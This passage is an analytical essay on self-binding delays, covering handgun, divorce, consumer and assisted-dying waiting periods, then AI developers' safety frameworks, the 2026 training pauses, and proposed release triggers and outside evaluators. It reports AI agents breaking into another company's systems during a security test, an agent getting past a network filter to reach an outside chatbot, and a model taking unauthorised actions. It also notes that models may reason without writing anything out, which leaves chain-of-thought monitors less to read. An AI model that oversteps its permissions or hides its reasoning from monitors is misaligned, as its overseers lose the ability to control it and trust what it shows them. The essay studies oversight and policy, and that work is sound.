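Her employer could instead let staff withdraw a resignation within three days. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) makes the same distinction between laws that delay an act and laws that let people undo it. Many places impose mandatory waiting periods before marriage, divorce, adoption and sterilisation. The paper reserves the term "cooling-off period" for laws that let consumers undo a large purchase or a contract, though other writers also use it for waiting periods. A right to undo is easier on people who have made up their minds, because they get what they want at once. But it is useless for irreversible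 acts, and the decision stands unless the person takes steps to undo it.

Nora also chose her delay. A law that made every employee wait three days would apply to people who never lose their temper, so it wouldn't be self-binding and would need a different justification.

### How long should the wait be?

Suppose the chance that someone is impaired starts at 0.8 and halves every two days. If she is still impaired when she acts, she does something irreversible that costs her 10. Otherwise she chooses well. Each day of waiting costs 0.2. After *t* days her expected loss is

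8 × 2^(−*t*/2) + 0.2*t*.

| Days of waiting | Expected loss from a wrong act | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 7.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The total is lowest with a wait of roughly seven and a half days. The wait doesn't have to be exact, because any length from five to eleven days keeps the total within about 0.3 of its minimum.

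Misjudging how fast the impairment fades is more serious. If the impairment took four weeks to halve instead of two days, each day of waiting would do more harm than good, and she would do best not to wait. P's mania lasts for months, so making him wait a week before he gave away his furniture would mostly postpone the loss.

If the impairment never fades, her expected loss is 8 plus whatever she loses by waiting, so a delay helps only if someone uses the time. Suppose an outside reviewer needs five days and stops three quarters of the impaired choices without blocking any sound ones. Her expected loss then falls to 3, including 1 from the wait. A company may feel pressure to release an AI model for as long as its rival's product is on sale, so a delay would help mainly by leaving time for more tests.

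### Waiting for a handgun

A mandatory delay suits handgun purchases well because rage and suicidal impulses often pass within days, the harm is irreversible, and most buyers lose little by waiting. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied every change in American states' waiting periods, which typically lasted two to seven days, from 1970 to 2014. They compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with changes in other states, adjusting for background checks, poverty, alcohol consumption and other differences. They estimated that waits reduced gun homicides by 17 percent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent.

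States choose when to pass such laws, so something else may have changed at the same time. Luca and his colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that forced 19 states to introduce a five-day wait between 1994 and 1998. They estimated that gun homicides fell by 17 percent and gun suicides by 6 percent. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so killers don't seem to have switched weapons. The suicide result from the longer period was weaker. It did not hold up when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend, and some estimates suggested that a few people had turned to other methods.

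Cooling off may not explain all of this. Luca and colleagues note that a would-be killer's opportunity can also pass during the wait, or the wait can deter a buyer whose bad motive is temporary. In both cases the intended victim survives, even if the buyer is still just as angry.

Reviewers have since disagreed about the strength of the evidence on homicide. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence as moderate for both firearm suicides and total homicides, while *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* calls the evidence on firearm homicides limited.

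More of the later research concerns suicide, and the estimates vary a good deal. Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023), in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, argue that the usual statistical method may have inflated earlier results. They still find a reduction, largely from a 6.1 percent fall in firearm suicides among people aged 21 to 34. Arnold and Priestley (2025), as summarised in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), estimate that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by about 5 percent and all suicides by about 2 percent.

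Powell (2026), in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls*, estimated that Wisconsin's 2015 repeal of its 48-hour wait raised handgun suicides by about 30 percent over the next four years. The result was barely statistically significant. Wisconsin's rate had been rising faster than the rates in the eight comparison states before the repeal, though Powell designed his method partly to handle such poor matches.

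*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026), the largest study so far, used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found that adopting a waiting period cut firearm suicides by 12 percent, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people. Longer waits had larger effects, as one would expect if delay is what helps. But some of the results are odd. The study reports a fall of 14.4 per 100,000 among white people, which is hard to reconcile with 0.92 overall when most Americans were white. The largest percentage effect was among people over 55, not young adults. And when states repealed their waiting periods, suicides by other means rose by 12.6 percent, more than firearm suicides did. Easier access to guns can't readily explain that, so something else was probably changing in those states.

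A reduction of around 5 percent in gun suicides seems a safer guess than 12 or 30. Even that guess needs some caution, because *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* rated five of six systematic reviews of firearm restrictions as critically low in quality. A small reduction can still save many lives. According to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, suicide attempts with a firearm are far more often fatal than other attempts, so a delay can help even if some people try another method.

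Arnold and Priestley also found that waiting periods worked best in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. A delay gives little protection to someone who can drive across the border and buy a gun that afternoon, and none to someone who already has a gun at home.

### Three days to cancel a purchase

American laws give consumers three days to cancel certain contracts. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) surveyed businesses that must offer this right, and they reported that few customers use it. Only five said that more than 10 percent of their customers cancelled, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014). Businesses that explained the right aloud as well as in writing were more than twice as likely to see cancellations as those that gave only written notice. Some customers who received only written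 notice probably never noticed that they could cancel.

The right to cancel may help buyers even if they rarely use it. In an interview for Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern suggested that sellers may offer better deals because buyers could back out. He added that the right costs a seller little more than some paper if nobody uses it.

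But he also thinks many buyers realise too late that they want to cancel. Someone who discovers in the second month that a product doesn't work may have been calm when she signed. She didn't know about the problem then, and she didn't learn of it during three days at home with the contract.

People may also leave a decision alone once they have made it. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that customers who had a cooling-off period didn't change their minds, even when they thought the alternative was better. About 30 percent responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. Nora's brother prompts her in the same way when he comes back with the letter. If she had already sent it and had three days to withdraw it, she would have to raise the matter with her manager herself, which would be embarrassing.

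### Waiting for a divorce

Starting in 2004, local courts in South Korea made couples wait between filing for divorce and receiving the decree, a rule that later became national law. The courts adopted it at different times, so researchers could compare places with and without it. *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee, 2013) found that the wait significantly lowered the divorce rate. *Between Calm and Passion* (Wie and Kim, 2015) found that couples filed as often as before but cancelled their filings more often.

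In an earlier draft paper, *Projection Bias in Divorce*, Lee (2010) interprets cancelled divorce filings as a sign of projection bias, the tendency to assume that one will go on feeling as one does now. That is probably true of some couples, but a cancellation doesn't prove that the filing was a mistake. A wife may withdraw because her husband pressed her to throughout the waiting period, or because she can't afford to live apart until the decree arrives.

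China's civil code lets either spouse withdraw a joint divorce application within thirty days, so one spouse's change of mind can stop the divorce even if the other still wants it. Zhang and Zhang report in *The divorce cooling-off period in China* that divorces fell after the rule took effect. We can't tell from the drop how many couples reconciled and how many included a spouse who still wanted to leave.

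A long wait can also make people miss important opportunities. Wong (2021), in *Can't Wait Any Longer*, studied states that had shortened their waiting periods for divorce. When the wait fell to a year and a half or less, older people remarried more often and younger people less often. Wong concludes that longer waits may save some marriages but can hurt older women who are poor after a divorce and could recover by remarrying.

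### When careful people have to wait too

*Regulation for Conservatives* (Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2003) offers a justification for imposing such rules on everyone. It calls a rule asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly benefits people who are making a mistake and burdens everyone else little or not at all. A short wait for a pistol seems to qualify. A target shooter loses very little by collecting hers on Friday instead of Monday, and the delay may help someone survive a suicidal crisis.

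Whether a wait passes this test depends partly on how many people are making a mistake. In the worked example, waiting seven and a half days imposes a loss of 1.5 on each person and prevents a loss of about 9.3 for each impaired person. If 30 people in a hundred are impaired, the wait prevents total losses of about 278 and imposes 150. If only 10 are impaired, it prevents about 93 and still imposes 150, most of which falls on the 90 people who had decided carefully.

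Whether a delay is enough also depends on what waiting does to the people who must wait. Many jurisdictions make women wait before an abortion. The US Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), a decision it overruled thirty years later. The lead opinion called it reasonable to believe that time for reflection makes an important decision more informed and deliberate. But the trial court had found that the delay would often be much longer than a day, because women had to make two visits and some lived far from a clinic. The trial court thought the burden would be worst for women with little money and for those who had trouble explaining their absence to a husband or employer.

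Opponents of these waits also object that a woman may have thought hard before she made the appointment but must wait anyway. Her options afterwards are not quite the same, since the pregnancy has advanced and she may be closer to a legal limit. Supporters can reply that waiting a day or two is a small burden if it avoids an irreversible mistake. Some supporters also want to protect the fetus, but that argument doesn't depend on anyone's judgment being impaired, so evidence about cooling off can't settle it.

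Canada's 2016 assisted dying law made a patient wait ten days after signing her request unless she was about to die or lose capacity. In 2021 Parliament dropped the wait for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Legislative Background*, health care providers said that these patients had usually thought carefully about their decision, often for a long time, and that the wait often prolonged suffering because patients refused medication so that they would still be able to consent.

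The opposition wanted to keep the ten-day delay. In a 2020 speech (openparliament.ca), the Conservative MP Michael Cooper argued that people do change their minds.

The two sides could agree on the facts and still disagree about how long the wait should be. Suppose the chance of impairment starts at 0.05, again halving every two days, and each day of suffering counts as 2 units of harm. If a wrong decision counts as 10 units, any wait makes things worse, but if a mistaken death counts as 1,000, the best wait is about six days.

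Under the same reform, dying patients whom practitioners had already approved could agree in advance to receive assistance in dying on a chosen date, even if they lost capacity before then. This gave patients less reason to refuse medication, so Parliament could have dealt with that problem while keeping the ten-day wait. But keeping the wait would have left people in pain for longer. The advance agreement is weaker than a Ulysses contract, because a practitioner must stop if the patient resists by words, sounds or gestures.

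Parliament required at least 90 days for assessing requests from people whose natural death was not reasonably foreseeable. Assessors are meant to use this time to find out whether treatment, counselling or disability support could relieve the person's suffering, so the delay can help even if the request doesn't come from a passing mood. Cooper wanted 120 days because patients often can't get palliative care or other support within 90. If he is right, some people will wait three months without getting any more help than they had when they asked.

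In 2023, 219 people in Ontario died with medical assistance on the day they requested it or the next day, about 30 percent of them on the same day, according to the Western Standard, a Canadian news site. Coelho (2025), a doctor on the committee that reviews such deaths, thinks these cases raise serious concerns. According to the Office of the Chief Coroner's *MAiD Death Review Committee Report 2024* (2024), only a small number of assisted deaths in the province have raised serious concerns. The figure of 219 doesn't show whether the concerns are justified, because a patient may have discussed assisted death with her family for a year before signing a request. Some of these patients could also have skipped the wait required by the old law, because they were about to die or lose capacity.

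A law could meet part of the objection by counting the delay from the day a patient first raises the subject with a doctor, not the day she signs the form. Someone who had been asking for months would then have little or no wait, while someone who first asked yesterday would still have ten days. Doctors would have to record those early conversations, and some patients might raise the subject early just to start the delay sooner.

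## What happened when AI developers tried to bind their release decisions?

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on the safeguards it needs before it trains or releases a model. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards it must have once a model has that ability. A strict framework also commits the company to stop if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

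### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and required a higher level for more dangerous models. If Anthropic's models became too dangerous for its existing safeguards, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until the safeguards were adequate.

The first version of Anthropic's policy had a narrow escape clause. Williams and Freund report that the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Version 2, in October 2024, widened the clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, even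 if no catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

Anthropic could also amend the policy itself. No outsider could prevent that, so the main thing holding the company to its promise was the criticism it would face for abandoning the promise.

A smaller revision shows how weak that constraint could be. In May 2025, the month it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. That may well be right, but the company reconsidered how strict the standard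 should be just when it had to comply, which is when temptation is most likely to affect anyone's reasoning.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general commitment to pause. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

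The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will maintain its ASL-3 protections, publish a Risk Report every three to six months and keep a public list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. Stronger protections against theft by states, which the old policy presented as Anthropic's own obligation, are now an industry-wide recommendation.

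Two commitments to delay remain in an appendix. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back its own until it either can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can show that their models are safe and Anthropic can't yet do the same.

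Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and relax them if rivals were lax, but now it starts from weaker ones and tightens them if rivals are strict or far behind. So neither commitment to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is also when the managers would be under the most pressure to release.

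Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 without restoring the old commitment. In April, it said that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, even if the policy didn't require one. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research, among other changes.

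### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky makes the fullest case for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0, though he writes in a personal capacity.

Karnofsky denies that Anthropic's policy was ever meant to work like Ulysses's ropes. He had hoped it would push companies to build safeguards quickly, give governments tested practices to turn into law and help people agree about the risks. A voluntary pause by one company "was never a major part of the hope". The policy had always allowed for revision. He admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and says the company is responsible for that. He says he would have pushed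 for a much less ambitious first version if he had expected people to treat any loosening as dishonourable.

He also argues that rigid rules can compel the wrong action if their authors misjudged the future. Staff may then follow the letter of a requirement they find unreasonable but ignore its purpose, or turn against safety work altogether.

Karnofsky's evidence comes from Anthropic's experience. The policy worked best on jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Defending against them required help from many busy departments, and he doubts they would have cooperated as well without a public goal. The results on security were mixed. The policy led the company to concentrate on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, perhaps drawing attention away from many duller fixes.

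People generally understood the next level to require protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time without pausing, potentially for years. He compares the new, more modest goals to a runner's goal of a personal best, which will probably produce a faster time than aiming for the world record.

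Anthropic's policy would have forced it to stop or slow down if it had declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds, so Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but it had the same incentive to deny a danger as the managers of the chemical plant. Anthropic can now describe a danger as high in a Risk Report without automatically having to stop anything.

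Finally, he thinks a pause by one company might achieve little. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a developer can't show that its models are safe but can't convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that if Anthropic paused under those conditions, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and some rivals would see an opportunity. It might also lose influence, because a proposal that all developers stop is most credible when it comes from the leading company.

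Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right one day, and has private notes on when it would be, but he has very little confidence that he could turn them into a reliable rule. He also considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed to use its escape clause, but feared that other companies would learn from this to scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

The argument about unachievable standards is the most convincing part of this defence. The argument about pressure is weaker than it looks, because if pressure to avoid a pause could distort Anthropic's view of whether a model was dangerous, it could also distort its view of whether a pause was worth promising.

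### What the staff had said

Karnofsky's account of the policy's purpose differs from what Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says he heard from other Anthropic employees. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Habryka wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. Some said the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka had replied that such protection was unachievable and that Anthropic would rewrite the standard before having to meet it. He excluded Karnofsky from the complaint because he had found Karnofsky consistent.

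Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said that he had only stated where the lines were and had never said they wouldn't move. That is a fair reading of his words, but if the company can move the lines, outsiders can learn little from them about when it will stop.

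Another employee, Drake Thomas, thinks version 3.0 is an improvement but conceded that much of the original text and many staff statements made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgment, his own included, and said it deserved criticism.

Mowshowitz concludes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He is glad that Anthropic announced the change openly and in advance. He doesn't argue that Anthropic should pause just because it once said it would, and Habryka calls the old policy unworkable. They object that people relied on it. Critics say Anthropic used the policy to recruit people worried about safety, to dismiss objections and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agrees that the policy played some part in recruitment but disputes that it was meant to head off regulation.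 He says Anthropic wanted to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them.

They also disagree about what made the policy effective. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz answers that the expected anger at loosening was what enforced the policy. If people do as Karnofsky wants, a company can drop a promise with little backlash whenever it has a plausible argument, and the people judging that argument will usually know less than the company does. But if critics punish every revision equally, companies will keep bad rules or avoid making rules at all.

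Habryka also doubts the success story. He roughly estimates that someone could jailbreak any current model with about ten hours' work, which would hardly slow a serious attempt to build a weapon. He admits that he has spent only about five hours on the question.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive partly because they had never thought a pause likely, and partly because the Risk Reports cover models that the company uses only internally. They think it is better to admit a constraint than to maintain a commitment one won't honour. They still worry that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

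### Was it a justified change of mind?

The five tests for a justified change of mind give each side something to say about version 3.0.

| Test | What Anthropic can claim | What critics can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reason unforeseen? | The authors of the 2023 policy didn't expect the evidence to stay ambiguous for so long | They did foresee careless rivals |
| New evidence? | Anthropic had more than two years' experience of the policy | Karnofsky himself says the poor prospects for regulation were old news |
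| View lasts? | Staff had discussed the change for about a year | The competition lasted just as long |
| Unaffected people agree? | GovAI's reviewers largely accept the reasons | Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and campaign for a pause |
| Accepted earlier? | METR's 2023 proposal let careful developers continue if others rushed ahead | The 2023 policy allowed this only in an extreme emergency |

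The test of earlier acceptance is awkward for Anthropic. METR's proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, let a developer continue only if it had tried every other way to prevent the danger and had told its staff, its board and governments that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic removed its commitment instead of using its own escape clause, while conceding that the situation it feared hadn't arisen.

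In Anthropic's favour, it acted rather like Jack, the patient who made an appointment to cancel his contract. After long discussion, it published its reasons before the strictest requirements fell due. But Jack was well at the time, and it is hard to call this a calm period for Anthropic. Its leaders already expected to reach the thresholds soon, and Karnofsky says the old policy was distorting the company's work every day.

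The evidence seems to support a narrower correction than the one Anthropic made. Some standards had proved vague and others unachievable, which is a good reason to rewrite them. It is a weaker reason to give up the commitment to pause in a close race, because that commitment was supposed to withstand the commercial pressure of such a race.

Williams and Freund reply that keeping the commitment and its escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that it was adding little to the overall risk, even when that was false. Version 3.0 doesn't remove that temptation. Anthropic may still justify a dangerous model by comparing its risks with those that competitors already pose. If the comparison plays a major role, though, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

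### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each held back some of their work in 2026. This counts as self-binding only if an earlier rule required it.

OpenAI's first pauses came in August, after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation in July. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company suspended for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and held its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. An earlier rule may have contributed to the pauses. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required the company to halt development of a model with "Critical" abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity,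 and had paused work on it that didn't meet stricter controls.

If the framework did cause that pause, it is the closest any trigger came in 2026 to working as intended. The commitment was still weak, because OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are adequate. It began releasing the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

OpenAI's later decisions look more like choices made at the time. In September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the company said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers, and reports that the company wanted to balance the model's capability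 against its unauthorised behaviour. That describes a judgment about one model, and other managers could have decided differently without breaking a rule.

Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links the pause to two incidents that came to light in late July, including one in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. These criteria were a modest form of self-binding, adopted only after the problems had begun. The scaling policy permitted the pause but did not require it, because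 neither of the situations in its appendix had arisen.

The clearest case of a free choice came on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the company was delaying its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he explains that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions). It therefore put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He says no incident prompted this.

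The standard was new, and the company's leaders set it themselves. Version 3.4 would have required a delay only if Anthropic had a clear lead or if all its competitors at the highest level had strong safeguards. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead is unlikely. He writes that Anthropic hopes to formalise the steps it has taken, which also suggests they weren't yet rules.

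### What chosen restraint can prove

These pauses support part of Karnofsky's case. A company without a binding commitment to pause still slowed down, in November alone and without an incident to explain. It could also choose which work to stop, whereas a rule written in 2023 might have stopped the wrong work. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so this decision didn't require him to abandon Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0.

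But a commitment matters most when leaders don't want to stop, and we can learn little about that from cases where they did. Companies announce their pauses but seldom disclose that they considered one and decided against it, so the public record makes voluntary restraint look more reliable than it is. Most of the 2026 decisions also followed an embarrassing incident or a troubling test, when continuing would have had its own drawbacks. Axios observed in September that neither company was stopping.

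November was a fairly easy time for Anthropic to show restraint. The company had raised $81 billion in a record stock market listing eleven days earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. One day's price can't show what investors thought of the delay, but it evidently didn't make the shares fall. The choice would be harder for a company that was short of money and had a rival already selling a better model.

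A finding in the same report could test Karnofsky's claim about risk assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. One way to cross the threshold in version 3.4 is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automated research could plausibly explain. METR's estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed it, because the policy measures overall abilities, not just well-specified tasks, and compares the pace with progress before AI contributed much to research. But this is the sort of close call in which Karnofsky felt pressure under the old policy. If he is right, Anthropic should now find it easier to say that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has also changed the threshold's definition twice since February, and said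 in July that the definition had proved difficult to make precise. That supports his doubts about fixed thresholds, but it also gives critics reason to watch who changes them and when.

Mowshowitz made a small commitment of his own in April, promising to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. He asked readers to remind him but didn't say how long the pause had to be. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" and says that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, a judgment its leaders will make.

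## How could an AI developer bind a future release decision well?

To be held to a delay even after its leaders change their minds, an AI developer would need a trigger so clear that its managers couldn't argue it hadn't been met, and an enforcer who didn't work for them. It would also need to set conditions for ending the delay, since Ulysses never told his crew when to untie him.

### Thresholds and safety cases

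Most safety frameworks use a capability threshold as the trigger. The alternative is to require a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. The two rules differ most when the evidence is unclear, because a threshold lets the company release a model unless tests show that it is dangerous, while a safety case requirement makes the company hold the model back until it can show that the model is safe.

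Suppose tests leave a company unsure about 60 models, of which 4 are dangerous. Under a threshold rule, the company would release all 60. Under a safety-case rule, it would release none, holding back 56 harmless models to stop the 4 dangerous ones. The safety-case rule is better if releasing a dangerous model is more than 14 times as bad as holding back a harmless one. Releasing a model that could help someone start a pandemic is surely that bad. But Karnofsky expects the evidence to stay unclear for a long time, and a company that had to hold back nearly every model for years would probably abandon the rule.

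People may be tempted to misjudge under either rule. Managers may deny that a model has reached a costly threshold, and those who write a safety case have a reason to believe their own argument. Gergel and Owen's scheme for P suggests a way to combine the two rules, because the signs on P's list lead to an assessment rather than directly to treatment. Similarly, a company could have to produce a safety case once a model reaches a numerical threshold that is hard to dispute, and someone else would then judge the case.

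### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested such a number on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

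−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a log-perplexity of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for later models.

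Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities emerge mainly as models get better at prediction. He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that his example of a milestone was a successor to the tools that monitor a model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it answers. The article adds that he did not say exactly what the milestone would be or who would verify it.

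Some evidence supports tying the limit to monitoring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers report that lower perplexity improves a model's ability to reason without writing anything out, which would leave a monitor less to read. They call this ability an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* lists:

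- Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger leaps in intelligence.

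The measure's most serious weakness as a trigger is that it misses later progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they are almost three years apart. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score could therefore have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. The limits are also hard to space because the floor is unknown. If the floor were 0.6 and the limits were 0.05 apart, the first three steps down from 0.8 would remove a quarter, a third and then half of the remaining avoidable error.

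Perplexity does have the advantage that a company can measure it before the product is finished. Outsiders can also follow a single number easily, provided they can trust it. They can't currently check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. An outside body could run the same secret text through every company's models and score them per character, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Perplexity would then be a reasonable first warning, as long as other tests covered the finished model.

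### Who could refuse the company?

Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require its board's approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability. A company's board can stop a release, so this would put the decision before people other than the managers. But directors answer to shareholders and worry about the same rivals as the managers do, so they would also be under pressure to release.

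Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from that pressure. In 2023, the company said the trustees would have no financial stake in Anthropic and would eventually choose most of its directors. It also said a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Those terms predate the stock market listing. The Trust comes closest to a veto when it must approve a Risk Report that relies on comparing Anthropic's models with those of its rivals. Otherwise, its main power is to replace directors after a bad decision, which is too late to stop a release.

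Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed in September 2026 to having them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but argues that the access is nothing like an employee's. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo has six people there for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. METR will study misbehaviour in a single large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which a Ulysses contract would need someone to do.

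OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. These are pilot projects, so OpenAI may still widen the access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic has given evaluators full employee-like access either, because companies have intellectual property to protect.

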